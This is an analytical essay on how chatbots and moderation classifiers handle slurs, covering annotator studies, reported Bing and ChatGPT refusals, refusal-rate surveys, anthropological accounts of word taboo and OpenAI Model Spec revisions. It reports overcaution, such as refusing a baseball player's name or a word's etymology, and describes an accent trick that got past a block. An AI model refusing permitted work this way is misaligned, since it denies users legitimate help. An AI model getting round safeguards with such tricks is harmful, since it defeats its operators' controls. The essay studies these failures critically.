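The annotators in *Harmful Speech Detection* agreed far more than those in Chance and colleagues' study, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. They too came from a group within AI, so the difference probably has more to do with what the researchers asked. The annotators in *Harmful Speech Detection* worked from a definition that listed eleven kinds of harmful post, nine of which applied only to authors from outside the group, and this settled many cases in advance. Chance and colleagues gave people no training and let them apply their own standards.

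A developer could get consistent labels by writing a similarly detailed definition. That consistency would show that annotators understood the developer's rule, but many of them might still disagree with it. If three of six members want to report a post and three don't, either label will seem wrong to half the group.

Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's "identity attack" scores, which run from 0 to 1. For each post, they calculated the absolute difference between the score and the share of annotators who would report the post. They then averaged these differences.

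| Slur | Average gap if the author is in the group | Average gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| F-slur | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for the n-word were close to what Black annotators wanted for non-Black authors and far from what they wanted for Black authors. The system received only the text, so it couldn't adjust a post's score for who wrote it, and in effect it scored everyone as an outsider. For the f-slur, its scores didn't closely match what annotators wanted for either members of the targeted group or outsiders. It gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once because the post used the British word for them.

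This comparison assumes that Perspective's score is the probability that a post is hateful, as Chance and colleagues acknowledge. Each share also depends on only a handful of annotators, so one person could change it by more than 0.1. That alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one for the n-word, but it might explain the small difference for the b-word.

### From wrong labels to refusals

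None of these studies measured refusals. The experiments by Xue and colleagues and by Kim and Kim did, but they didn't isolate slurs.

A filter with GPT-4's original error rate would block about 9 in 100 replies like those that Gligorić and colleagues tested. The rate might differ for the student's question, since none of the replies was a question about a word's origin. It might also differ for the legal assistant's request, which combines an instruction to translate with a statement full of abuse. A classifier given only the statement has less information than one also given the instruction.

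The error rates are weaker evidence about refusals by the model itself, which might label the assault victim's statement hateful and still translate it.

The error rate of a score-based filter also depends on the operator's cut-off. In the sample that Chance and colleagues used, Perspective gave every post containing the n-word an identity attack score of at least 0.40. A filter that blocked posts at or above that score would have blocked all 100 posts, including the friendly ones. A higher cut-off would have let through some of the friendly posts, but also any abusive posts with similar scores.

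## What have linguists and other scholars objected to?

Researchers testing classifiers found the error rates above, but most complaints about chatbots come from users whose questions went unanswered. Several concern the new Bing, which Microsoft (2023) launched that February as a search engine that could summarise web results and chat with the user.

### Looking up a word or a name

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who defends quoting slurs in class, reports in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bing Chat and ChatGPT-4 Reject Queries That Mention Kike Hernandez* that both systems refused queries containing the n-word, the f-slur or "kike", a slur for Jews, and probably other words. "Kike" is also a Spanish nickname for Enrique, so the systems refused to discuss the baseball player Kike Hernández. They also refused to explain the origin of the f-slur, which is the student's question, or to find reviews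 of Randall Kennedy's history of the n-word, which has the word as its title. Volokh learned of the problem from Jacob Mchangama, who runs a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University.

Adding an accent avoided the refusal, though Volokh points out that few people would think of doing so. Queries about "Kiké Hernández" produced results, and a query about the origin of the slur "Kiké" produced an explanation of the unaccented word. The system evidently had the information and could identify which word the user meant. Since the accent changes neither the subject nor the purpose of the question, this is good evidence that the spelling triggered the refusal, as it would with a filter that matches strings of letters.

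Volokh's main objection is that people make rules against saying or printing slurs to avoid offending listeners, and such rules make no sense when the "listener" is a computer program. This objection would apply even if the systems never confused a name with a slur. He also thinks a search engine should help people learn about all subjects, including offensive ones. He excludes information that could cause physical harm, such as how to poison someone, but a word's etymology doesn't carry that risk.

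One reply is that the program's answer still reaches a person. Popular Science's *Microsoft’s take on AI-powered search struggles with accuracy* reports that Bing gave the children of Mark Hachman, a PCWorld journalist, a list of ethnic slurs when asked for cultural nicknames. Bing warned that some nicknames were derogatory but didn't separate those from the harmless ones. A child who asks for nicknames hasn't asked for slurs, so the listener argument gives no reason to tolerate that answer. The incident is a reason to take care over the program's replies, but the block that Volokh describes depended on what the user typed.

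A better defence of blocking queries is that it protects a third person, such as the schoolboy's classmate. But a slur is no evidence of bad intentions when the word is a baseball player's name, and only weak evidence when the user asks where the word comes from. Volokh's listener argument doesn't address this defence, but his examples weaken it because they show that the block also stopped queries with many innocent purposes.

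### Working with other languages and old texts

In *My Dinners with GPT-4*, the philosopher Justin E. H. Smith published long conversations with Bing that move between eight languages, including Yakut and Ge'ez. Bing flagged his use of the French word for the Mongolian language as a possible violation of its content policy, probably because related French words have also been used as insults for people with Down's syndrome. If so, he ran into the same problem as the baseball fans when he was naming a language.

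His transcripts include another example of a system reacting to wording, though without a slur. Bing refused to write a poem in praise of guns, but then wrote poems in praise of the ivory carvings, barrels and bullets of old pistols, and finally of pistols in general. When he asked again for a poem about guns, it refused. The gradual approach may have helped him get the pistol poem, but it can't explain why the next request failed. He concludes that the real danger of AI is that it will limit what people can say, and do so "without thinking at all".

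Scholars who build historical collections have argued against removing offensive words from them. *American Stories* (2023), a dataset of old American newspapers, keeps such words because filtering them out would invalidate research on how meanings have changed. For example, a historian tracing when newspapers began to treat a word as an insult needs the articles that printed it. But *American Stories* recommends against using the collection to train generative models, so its reasons for keeping these words do not support building a chatbot that imitates the newspapers' language.

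*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) makes an argument of that kind and describes language models trained only on Polish texts from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model produced a hostile stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model imitated a demographic study but made up the numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, within three lines, a total of 82,000 for the whole province. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice.

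The developers of these Polish models argue that suppressing the prejudiced output would make the models less valuable for historical research. That is reasonable for a historian studying how people wrote about Jews, though the invented numbers show that such a model is not a source of facts about them. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes plans to add safety warnings and guardrails to future public releases of its model, which was trained mostly on American and British texts. Developers can follow both policies by giving historians an unfiltered model and the public one with safeguards.

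A legal assistant has to work with court records that contain slurs. *Pile of Law* (2022), a 256-gigabyte collection of legal texts, notes that many of its racist epithets appear where a court is describing the facts of a case. Its creators left the texts unfiltered so that developers could use them to train filters that take context into account. They also acknowledge that historical precedents are more likely to contain toxic language because the legal system enforced discriminatory laws. A filter therefore shouldn't treat every offensive passage in a judgment as a quotation.

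These projects all concern what a collection or model should contain. They support the case for keeping offensive words available to researchers, but they aren't reports of a chatbot refusing a researcher's request.

### Arguing for controversial opinions

Mchangama's think tank has measured refusals directly, although it tested prompts about opinions, not slurs. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) gave 28 prompts to each of five chatbots. They asked for the arguments people make for a controversial view in ten prompts and for a Facebook post defending one in the other 18. The topics included abortion, transgender athletes and the origin of Covid-19. The chatbots complied 59% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 36% for Anthropic's Claude to 93% for AI21 Labs' chatbot.

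The think tank The Future of Free Speech (2025) then gave 64 prompts to each of eight models. The table shows how often each model complied. The last column gives the overall rate for the same company's chatbot in 2024.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | Company's 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
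| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

Refusals fell for all three companies in both surveys. The size of the fall is uncertain because the second survey used more prompts and covered other topics. The researchers also submitted each prompt only once, in English, so some results may reflect an unusually strict or lenient response.

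In both years, most systems were more willing to explain other people's arguments than to write a post making them. In 2024, Claude supplied all the arguments requested but wrote none of the posts. This resembles the distinction between mentioning a word and using it, because explaining a belief doesn't commit the writer to it. Bing's reported block on slurs made no such distinction.

In their 2024 survey, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also ran their 28 prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only one. ChatGPT refused eight, so the tool's flags can't explain at least seven of the refusals. The model's own training is the more likely cause.

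The think tank's criticism of written policies applies more directly to slurs. In 2024 the company Inflection prohibited users of its chatbot, Pi, from using "slurs or dehumanizing language", wording that Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama called too broad. None of the policies they reviewed made an exception for people such as journalists who report on hate speech. By 2025 Google's policy said it might make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, but the clause was judged too vague to count in the second survey. A lexicographer couldn't have told from most of these policies whether her work broke the rules.

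Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also broaden Volokh's listener argument. Because a chatbot usually answers only the person who asked, they conclude that most limits on hate speech, if any are needed, should apply to the services that publish it. Their argument doesn't cover the schoolboy, who can hand his classmate the note without publishing it.

### Writing in a minority dialect

Smith and colleagues make the most explicitly linguistic objection. They argue that chatbots reinforce standard language ideology by treating standard American English as the default. Sociolinguists use this term for the belief that one variety of a language, usually the one spoken by people with more prestige, is better or more correct than the others. Linguists reject that ranking because every variety is equally capable of expression.

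Smith and colleagues also object that a system may mistake a harmless request in a minority dialect for hateful speech and refuse it, which gives speakers of that dialect a worse service. They cite earlier research that criticised moderation tools for making blanket assumptions about reclaimed slurs in African American English. Tests by Sap and colleagues support the claim that classifiers misjudge the dialect, but Smith and colleagues don't measure how often this leads to a refusal.

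Stranisci and colleagues raise a related objection to what they call "epistemic erasure", in which filters remove mentions of marginalised groups from training text and other filters then flag similar mentions when people use the model. One of their examples is a sentence from a review that describes one character with a slur for lesbians that some lesbians have reclaimed, and another as an African-American drag queen. Automated systems flagged the sentence, but human annotators would have kept it. A literary critic who pasted it into a chatbot might therefore have trouble getting help with it.

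### Objections to what chatbots write

Some of the same scholars think that chatbots produce demeaning language too readily. Smith and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Its replies to eight of them contained more stereotypes and more demeaning or condescending content than its replies to standard American and British English. ChatGPT also dropped more than 84% of the features of those eight varieties in its replies, compared with 22% for standard American English and 28% for British. When ChatGPT imitated a user's dialect, native speakers often found the result demeaning.

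Smith and colleagues warn that a model that imitates a dialect well could help outsiders pose as members of a community, as Russian disinformation bots did when they pretended to be Black Americans. Making chatbots more willing to write in a dialect would therefore not satisfy them. But a chatbot that never writes in the dialect serves its speakers worse than other users, and the paper does not resolve this conflict. Letting users choose the dialect of the reply would be a partial answer, though it wouldn't stop impostors.

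Slang may also affect the tone of a reply. In *Guardrails, not Guidance*, Tint (2025) took 500 pairs of questions from Quora and measured how close each question was to a list of 57 queer slang terms by comparing the numerical representations that a language model gives to texts. Tint then put the questions to seven models and used a classifier to score the emotions in the replies. In all seven, questions closer to the slang drew more negative and less positive replies.

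Slang may not have caused the difference. Tint didn't select questions that contained slang, and the two questions in a pair could be about different things. A question about coming out to hostile parents might score as close to queer slang without containing any, and a sympathetic reply to it would probably contain some negative emotion. Tint suggests that safety measures may especially disadvantage queer users because their language can include reclaimed slurs, but the experiment didn't test that.

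### How good is the evidence?

Few of these complaints come from linguists. Volokh and Mchangama approach the subject through law and free speech, and their accounts aren't independent, because Mchangama alerted Volokh to the blocked queries and The Volokh Conspiracy later publicised Mchangama's 2024 survey. JEHS is a philosopher. Only Smith and colleagues build their case mainly on linguistics, and they don't document a specific refusal over a slur. Lexicographers and translators have obvious reasons to complain, but none of the refusals described here happened to one. They may not publish their failed queries.

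Some early complaints came from outside scholarship. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Culture Wars Are Coming for ChatGPT* (2023) describes right-wing commentators who collected examples of liberal bias, including ChatGPT's avoidance of the n-word. According to National Review's *Why You Can’t Make ChatBotAI Say Racial Slurs, No Matter What*, pranksters asked whether it would be ethical to say a slur if nothing else could defuse a nuclear weapon, then posted replies stating that it would never be acceptable. These replies are poor answers to a moral question, but they aren't refusals. Readers also can't tell from a posted reply what came earlier in the conversation or how many attempts it took.

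Volokh's evidence is also one person's report of a few queries, but he gave the wording and found a version that worked, so anyone could have checked the result at the time. JEHS published long transcripts, which let readers see what led up to the refusals about guns.

It is harder to say which complaints still apply. The audit by Stranisci and colleagues dates from 2026, but it tested filters, not chatbots. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) did examine chatbots, but it was about political speech. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warned that chatbots' answers could spread restrictive governments' limits on speech to free countries, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. The complaint that chatbots won't explain a slur's origin still rests on systems from 2023. Repeating Volokh's queries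 on a current chatbot, with and without the accent, would be an easy way to check whether it still holds.

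## Do these refusals treat words as having power of their own?

Bing's reported block on slurs, which Volokh got past with an accent mark, seemed to depend only on a word's spelling. Anthropologists have described people in many societies avoiding words in a similar way, such as hunters who give up everyday words in case their prey is listening. Critics who say that chatbots treat slurs as dangerous in themselves are in effect accusing developers of sharing the belief that words have power of their own.

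### Word magic as a language ideology

The English writers C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards attacked this belief, which they called word magic, in *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923). They argued that a word is connected to the thing it stands for only through people's thoughts. A speaker thinks of a dog and says "dog", and a listener who knows English then thinks of a dog too. A word therefore does nothing unless somebody understands it. Word magic is the mistaken belief that a word acts directly on the thing, for example that saying a demon's name might summon it.

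The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who had lived among the Trobriand Islanders near New Guinea, contributed an essay to the same book. He traced the belief to infancy, when a baby cries and an adult comes, and later the child says a name and the person or toy appears. He thought that people who learn to speak this way come to feel that a word gives them power over what it names, and that the same feeling lies behind magical spells. He also held that much ordinary speech is a form of action, like the calls fishermen use to coordinate their nets, so in his view people are mistaken only about how words have effects.

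Linguistic anthropologists would class word magic as a language ideology, meaning a community's often unspoken beliefs about what language is and does. The anthropologist Michael Silverstein introduced the idea in 1979. Standard language ideology, which Smith and colleagues find in chatbots, is another example.

### Words that act even in quotation

Saying "I promise" makes a promise. The philosopher J. L. Austin called such utterances performative and pointed out that they work only in the right circumstances. A wedding, for instance, needs a willing couple and someone with the authority to marry them. Performatives also lose their force in a report, so someone who says "She promised him a refund" has not promised anything.

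Swear words behave differently. Someone who complains that a neighbour told her to "fuck off" has sworn too, even though she is only reporting what he said. Fleming (2014), in *Whorfian Pragmatics Revisited*, calls such words "rigid performatives", a term he introduced in 2011, because saying them has an effect in every context. Part of his evidence is the phrase "the F-word", which English speakers wouldn't need if they could mention the word itself without swearing.

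In *Introduction* (Fleming and Lempert, 2011), the anthropologists Fleming and Lempert write that taboo expressions "seem to have their context coiled tight inside". The word "seem" matters because they are describing communities whose members act as if sounds had power, a view the two anthropologists don't share. They also say that performativity comes in degrees, which helps their account fit the experiments by Cepollaro and colleagues, who found that quoting a slur reduces the offence without removing it. Slurs would then be fairly but not completely rigid.

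Some taboos ignore context more thoroughly than others. Fleming compares three, which differ in what can cancel them.

| Taboo | Does it matter whom or what the speaker is talking about? | Does it matter what the word means? |
|---|---|---|
| Sinhalese: the ordinary verb for "eat", which is disrespectful when applied to a Buddhist monk | Yes | Yes |
| Semai (Malaysia): the name of an animal that someone nearby is eating | No | Yes |
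| Rural Mongolia: the name of a woman's parent-in-law | No | No |

A Sinhalese speaker can use the ordinary verb for "eat" in front of a monk, as long as someone other than the monk is eating. The Semai believe that an animal's spirit may send a stomach illness if anyone names the animal during the meal. Yet their substitute name for the civet contains the everyday word for the linsang, another animal. That word is taboo only when it means a linsang. In the Mongolian case, a woman whose mother-in-law was named Tegsh avoided the word *tegsh*, "level", and even *tevsh*, a wooden platter, because it sounded similar.

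Bing's block on Kike Hernández belongs in the bottom row, since it applied even though the name referred to a baseball player. It was narrower than the Mongolian taboo in one respect, because a near-match with an accent got through. But similar behaviour can have different causes. The Mongolian women knew that a platter was not their mother-in-law and avoided the word out of respect, whereas a filter that compares strings of letters has no information about what the words mean.

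Fleming thinks people avoid sound-alikes because of what they believe about language, not because its structure forces them to. Many communities have no taboo on names, and others avoid the names but not the words that resemble them. Institutions can encourage these beliefs. As examples, he and Lempert cite royal edicts in Tahiti against words that sounded like the king's name, and the American ban on broadcasting obscenities between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The broadcasting rule is a doubtful example, because its hours suggest a worry about children in the audience, and a regulator who thought the words harmful in themselves would have no reason to allow them at midnight.

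Fleming and Lempert also argue that prohibiting a word tends to increase its power. The response to ChatGPT's refusals gives some support to this. According to Vice's *Conservatives Are Obsessed With Getting ChatGPT to Say the N-Word*, people built elaborate scenarios to trick the chatbot into producing that one word, which they would have had little reason to do if it had printed the word on request.

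### Intention, effect and repetition

Jane Hill, an American linguistic anthropologist, studied how racism persists in a country where almost everyone condemns it. She attributed this partly to a language ideology she called "personalist". *Linguistic Ideology, White Racism, and the Agony of Trent Lott* (Hill, 2003) defines it as the view that meaning comes from the speaker's intentions. On this view, a speaker who meant no harm has said nothing racist, and "I was only joking" is a complete defence. A review of her later book, People With Voices' *The everyday language of white racism by Jane H. Hill* (2009), explains that judging remarks this way ignores their impact.

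In the preface to *The Everyday Language of White Racism*, first published in 2008, Hill explained that she did not say racist epithets aloud because she had learned as a teacher that even carefully framed examples could cause students great pain. In print, she spelled them out. She thought that a form such as "n….r" gives writer and reader a "false comfort", since each can feel like a person who would never write the word while relying on the other to know it. She accepted that the full spelling would hurt some readers, and apologised to them. She also admitted that writing the words might give her a shameful pleasure.

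Hill's rule for speech covered every epithet, including quoted ones, but she judged words by their effect on listeners and did not think the sounds themselves had power. Such effects can occur without any bad intention. A post on the Blog of the APA (2025) observes that a deadname, a name that a transgender person no longer goes by, may sting just as much when the speaker uses it from ignorance or habit. The post attributes this to a social taboo on the name and notes that people can become strongly attached to taboos. Someone who didn't know the person's history would hear nothing wrong.

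The American philosopher Judith Butler argues in *Burning Acts* (1996) that a slur gets its force from repetition. Anyone who utters a racial slur is citing earlier speakers, and so "making linguistic community with a history of speakers". Because no single speaker created that force, Butler thinks it is hard to hold one speaker fully accountable for the injury, though the injury is real.

*Burning Acts* applies this to a case from St. Paul, Minnesota, where a white teenager burned a cross in front of a Black family's house. In 1992 the US Supreme Court struck down the local ordinance prosecutors had charged him under, and the majority treated the burning cross as expressing a viewpoint. Butler objects that the opinion's phrase "someone's front yard" leaves out the family's race, and that the Court ignored the Ku Klux Klan's use of burning crosses to mark people for violence. Without that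 history, it would be hard to see the cross as a threat. A filter that looks only for banned words also ignores context, so it would excuse some threats and block some harmless quotations.

If repetition gives a word its force, a different kind of repetition may change that force. In *Excitable Speech*, Butler (1997) argues that speakers can't fully control the effects of what they say, so an insult can end up serving the people it was meant to injure, as "queer" did. Butler therefore urges caution about laws against hateful speech, especially where rap or other art repeats injurious language to oppose the injury.

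Butler is writing about the state, and a chatbot that refuses to edit the comedian's biography can't stop him from performing. But the refusal does hinder the kind of repetition that might weaken the slur. Butler's argument doesn't guarantee that repetition will weaken the slur, since bigots repeat it too.

### The charge as an argument

Set out in steps, the charge against a blanket rule runs as follows:

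1. The policy forbids the word, whatever anyone is doing with it.
2. Only a belief that the word has power of its own would justify such a policy.
3. So the policy embodies word magic.

The first premise is true of a blocklist, and of a written ban on "slurs" if reviewers apply it literally, but not of later policies that make exceptions for quotation and discussion.

The second premise is ambiguous because "power of its own" has two meanings. It may mean that a word can affect people regardless of the speaker's intent. Hill's students and the hurt caused by a careless deadname suggest that this is often true, so a developer who believes it isn't superstitious. Or it may mean that a word has its effect regardless of the speaker's intent, the listener and the word's history. That would be word magic, but a developer could justify a blanket rule without believing in it. The developer may simply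 find harmful uses too hard to tell from the rest, just as airports limit all liquids in hand luggage because it is too hard to pick out the dangerous ones.

A developer could have at least four reasons of this sort. They are reconstructions, not explanations that a company gave for a particular block.

Hill could look at her class and decide what to say, but a chatbot answers strangers, including children and people who have had the word shouted at them. Taboos also vary, and Allan's *Obscenity, slurs, and taboo* defines one as a ban that holds for a particular community, at a particular time and in particular contexts. A company that serves many communities may adopt the strictest rule to avoid working out which one applies.

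People can also use quotation as a pretext, as when a schoolboy puts his insult in quotation marks. A blanket rule against slurs prevents this, but it also blocks everyone who quotes them honestly.

A third concern is that a screenshot of a chatbot printing a slur can circulate without the question that prompted it, and the company's name will be on it. Refusing for this reason protects the company more than anyone else, but it is an ordinary commercial reason.

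Finally, judging context costs money and produces errors, whereas matching a string is nearly free. A developer handling millions of messages may prefer a crude rule whose mistakes are predictable. This argument was more persuasive when human review was the only alternative. The prompt that Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 removed most of its false alarms about counterspeech, although the model may have missed slightly more abuse.

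The second premise is false, because a sensible person could adopt a blanket rule for any of these reasons. But none of them shows that the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks for the student, the legal assistant and the comedian.

People once made a similar complaint about rules against swearing. According to The New Republic, progressive writers called such taboos absurd because nobody had explained how merely hearing a word could corrupt a person's morals, and many progressives have since imposed taboos of their own, including the stigma on the n-word. The comparison is unfair to the newer taboo in one respect, because it is fairly easy to explain how a slur might hurt a person who has been its target.

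### Cases that separate the two explanations

Even if a blanket rule could have ordinary reasons, a critic can make the weaker claim that some refusals occur where none of those reasons applies. Ordinary caution and the belief that words have power of their own often lead to the same behaviour, so only certain cases can distinguish them.

A system that answers questions about "the f-slur" but refuses them when the user spells the word out does not necessarily treat the word as having power of its own. A developer who feared the letters would want that result, but so would one who hoped to spare readers. A better test is a request with a bad purpose. If the system writes the schoolboy's note when he masks the slur with an asterisk but refuses the student who spells it out, it can't be much use against pretexts. Bing's accent loophole suggests the same weakness, because a bully could have added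 an accent as easily as Volokh did, though nobody reports trying to get abuse out of Bing that way.

Stand-ins for taboo words can also become taboo. Fleming notes that the letter "F" already works as a swear word in "eff you". If a filter blocked the phrase "the n-word" in a calm question, it would be banning the polite substitute as well as the slur. The goal of sparing readers the slur would not explain that.

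Refusals of innocent homographs, words that merely share a slur's spelling, are harder to explain as ordinary caution, because keeping a baseball player's name from his fans protects nobody. The best explanation is that the developer accepted some errors to avoid the work of checking. If so, we would expect the developer to add an exception for the name once someone reports the error, provided the exception is easy to add. By contrast, a Mongolian daughter-in-law who avoided the word *tevsh* would not have started saying it because somebody pointed out that it meant a platter.

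Concern about listeners mostly doesn't apply to private requests, because the student with the etymology question, unlike the students in Hill's classes, has asked about the word. The developer may still worry about people who could see the exchange later. Fleming and Lempert point out that taboos often make speakers attend to absent listeners, such as spirits, God or a broadcasting regulator. The developer's worry has some basis, since the student can post the exchange online. But a screenshot of a sober etymology would embarrass few companies, because dictionaries print the same information. The main remaining concern is the difficulty of telling her question from the schoolboy's.

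### Saying a slur to stop a bomb

The case that drew the most attention was a deliberately absurd question about a nuclear weapon. The journalist Aaron Sibarium was among those who put it to ChatGPT in February 2023. According to AlterNet, the chatbot told him that it is "never morally acceptable to utter a racial slur", even in such a scenario, and advised considering the long-term impact of our actions and looking for alternatives.

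Critics took the answer as a sign that something was wrong with the people behind the chatbot. Liv Boeree, another Twitter user, said it summed up what people mean by "woke institutional capture". On 6 February, Elon Musk responded with one word, "Concerning." In a post that Vice quotes, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro called people illiterate or "morally illiterate" if they couldn't see the problem with treating a slur as worse than millions of deaths.

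Defenders thought the critics were taking software too seriously. Vice stressed that ChatGPT isn't sentient and doesn't understand anything, and that OpenAI had filtered it to reduce racist and sexist biases. AlterNet wondered why Musk should care whether a chatbot would say the n-word. Goforth reported in the Daily Dot that some people were baffled that anyone would construct such a scenario.

The defenders are right that one reply is poor evidence of a company's values. Some of the coverage also exaggerated the reply. A news story quoted by Outside the Beltway said that ChatGPT would "prefer to detonate a nuclear weapon" rather than use a slur. In the reply quoted by AlterNet, ChatGPT states no such preference. It rules out the slur, then avoids the consequence by recommending alternatives that the scenario had excluded.

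Philosophers invent strange scenarios like this one to find out whether a rule has exceptions, and nearly everyone would make an exception here, so the strangeness doesn't excuse the answer. ChatGPT's lack of understanding doesn't excuse it either, because the person who asked was still answered badly.

The four ordinary reasons explain this answer less well than they explain a blocked question. ChatGPT could have replied "Yes, say it" without printing any slur, so a rule against slurs in its output did not require this answer. Saying yes would not have exposed readers to the word or given bullies an insult to send. Only the fear of screenshots fits, since a company might not want pictures of its chatbot approving of slurs, but the answer ChatGPT gave also led to an embarrassing screenshot.

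An absolute rule need not involve magic either. Some people think torture is wrong even to stop a bomb, and they don't credit it with supernatural effects. But they can point to a victim, whereas the slur in the bomb scenario works like a password and demeans nobody. Today in the Markets' *Outrage ChatGPT won't say slurs* describes a later variant in which a user told the free version of ChatGPT that it could save a billion white people from a painful death by saying a slur too quietly for anyone to hear. ChatGPT still wouldn't agree to say it.

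Taken at face value, the replies come close to word magic, because ChatGPT condemns saying the slur even when nobody hears it and it targets nobody. But word magic is a belief about what a word causes, and ChatGPT never explained what saying the slur would cause, let alone how that could be worse than the explosion.

The replies more likely came from training than from any theory of words. Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’* that same month that ChatGPT was supposed to stick to a script on "tricky topics" such as hate. A model that has learned to answer questions about slurs with firm disapproval will probably do the same when the question is about a bomb, just as the model that had learned to refuse a question about blowing up a house also refused one about blowing up a balloon. No outsider has shown that this happened, but it would explain the word "never", the vague moralising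 and the failure to engage with the scenario.

### What a policy implies and what its authors believe

A chatbot's behaviour can fit word magic even if nobody at the company believes in it. A hotel with no thirteenth floor follows a rule that makes sense only if thirteen is unlucky, but its owner may think the idea ridiculous and have skipped the number for guests who believe it. A chatbot's developer may likewise be deferring to customers who are attached to the taboo, or may be copying another firm's blocklist or failing to notice how a rule works in unusual cases. OpenAI did not stand by everything ChatGPT wrote that month. Bass (2023) reported in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone that its maker just publicly promised* that the company had promised to fix the chatbot's "glaring and subtle biases", though that doesn't show that it counted the bomb reply among them.

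The charge is therefore weak as a claim about what developers think, but more plausible as a claim about what users might learn from their systems. Fleming and Lempert suggest that carefully avoiding a word can strengthen the impression that its power lies in its sound or spelling. A user who gets an explanation when a slur is spelled with an accent, and a refusal when it isn't, might reasonably draw that lesson. Nobody seems to have tested whether users do.

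Applying these ideas to chatbots is an inference. Fleming, Lempert, Hill and Butler developed them to explain how people speak, and no anthropologist appears to have applied word magic or rigid performativity to language models in print. Smith and colleagues come closest, since they analyse chatbots in terms of language ideology, but they study standard English rather than taboo. An anthropologist studying the matter properly would probably interview the people who write the policies and ask them why a baseball player's name was disallowed.

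## How have developers changed their rules on quotation and discussion?

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how ChatGPT and the company's other models should behave. OpenAI reissues it in dated versions. Every version compared here restricts slurs, but the reason for the restriction and the exceptions to it have changed.

| | May 2024 | February and April 2025 | October 2025 |
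|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that covers slurs | No content unsuitable for work | No hateful content targeting protected groups | Same as February |
| Can a user or developer override it? | No | No | No |
| Exception for discussion | Scientific and creative contexts that are safe for work | Critical, analytical or educational contexts, without endorsement | Same, but "from an objective point of view" |
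| Text the user supplies | Never refuse to transform or analyse it | Comply with "limited requests" involving restricted or sensitive content | Same as February |
| Reclaimed slurs | Rule doesn't mention them | Rule doesn't mention them | Rule doesn't mention them |

### May 2024: unsuitable for work

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) listed slurs as "not safe for work" content, along with erotica, extreme gore and unsolicited profanity. The test was whether the content would be appropriate in a conversation in a professional setting. Because "unsolicited" applied only to profanity, a user's request could make swearing acceptable but not a slur.

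A workplace standard works better for insults than for quotations. The schoolboy's note would be out of place in any office, but lawyers, historians and dictionary editors discuss slurs as part of their jobs. The draft allowed for "scientific and creative contexts", but only those that were safe for work, so it did not settle whether quoting a slur was acceptable.

OpenAI protected quotation mainly through a separate exception for what it called transformation tasks, which overrode the rule on slurs. Under this exception, the model should "never refuse the task of transforming or analyzing content" that the user had supplied. It covered translating, paraphrasing, summarising and classifying, provided that the model added no significant new information. The user had to supply the text itself, not just a link or a book title.

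The legal assistant could therefore have had her witness statement translated, slurs included. The student had a weaker claim to the exception, because she supplied a single word and wanted its history, which is new information. But the rule on slurs restricted only what the model wrote, so it did not prevent the model from answering her with a stand-in for the word.

The draft's passage on neutral language came close to a use–mention rule. By default, the model should avoid biased or loaded terms unless it was quoting them directly or attributing them to a source. This exception probably didn't permit quoted slurs, because the rule against unsuitable content took precedence. OpenAI also didn't explain whether "loaded terms" included slurs.

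OpenAI distinguished quotation from use more firmly for instructions. If a user pastes in a web page containing the words "ignore your instructions", the model should treat the quoted order as information and not obey it. Quoting an order removes its force, as quoting a promise does in Austin's account. OpenAI didn't extend this principle to slurs. The experiments give it some reason not to, since participants still found quoted slurs somewhat offensive.

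The draft is a poor guide to ChatGPT's behaviour at the time. OpenAI said it had not yet used the document in that form for training. But it had based parts of the draft on guidance it already used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kinds of replies people prefer.

### February 2025: hateful content

The 12 February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* had a rule against hateful content that targeted protected groups, such as those defined by race, religion or sexual orientation. Hateful content included slurs, insults and any demeaning or dehumanising language. The rule allowed "references or depictions" of such content in critical, analytical or educational contexts, as long as they didn't endorse or legitimise it.

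This is closer to the reason most people object to slurs than a standard of office manners is. It also treats slurs and swearing separately. Avoiding swear words is a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, and a user can override it without mentioning swearing. OpenAI's example is a request to speak like a realistic pirate. The rule on hateful content belongs to the strongest level, then called "platform", so neither users nor companies that build products on OpenAI's models can switch it off.

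The student's question fits the permission for educational contexts, but the rule doesn't specify whether the model should spell out the slur in its answer. The answer could count as a reference to hateful content whether it uses the
phrase "the slur dates from" or prints the word itself.

OpenAI illustrated the rule with three requests that the model should refuse. One user wants new ways to taunt a boy at school for being gay, another wants reasons to put Christians in camps, and a third wants a roommate advertisement that excludes white people. None of the requests contains a slur, so a model can't identify them by looking for slurs. But OpenAI gave no example under this rule of an acceptable quotation or of an innocent request that contains a slur.

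OpenAI did give a pair of contrasting examples for the word "bomb". Under its rule on illegal activity, the model should give the formula to a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. OpenAI says that "just mentioning a bomb" without suggesting harmful intent is no reason to refuse. The model should decline if the user wants the volume to work out how many explosives to buy. A similar pair for slurs could have contrasted the student's question with the schoolboy's request.

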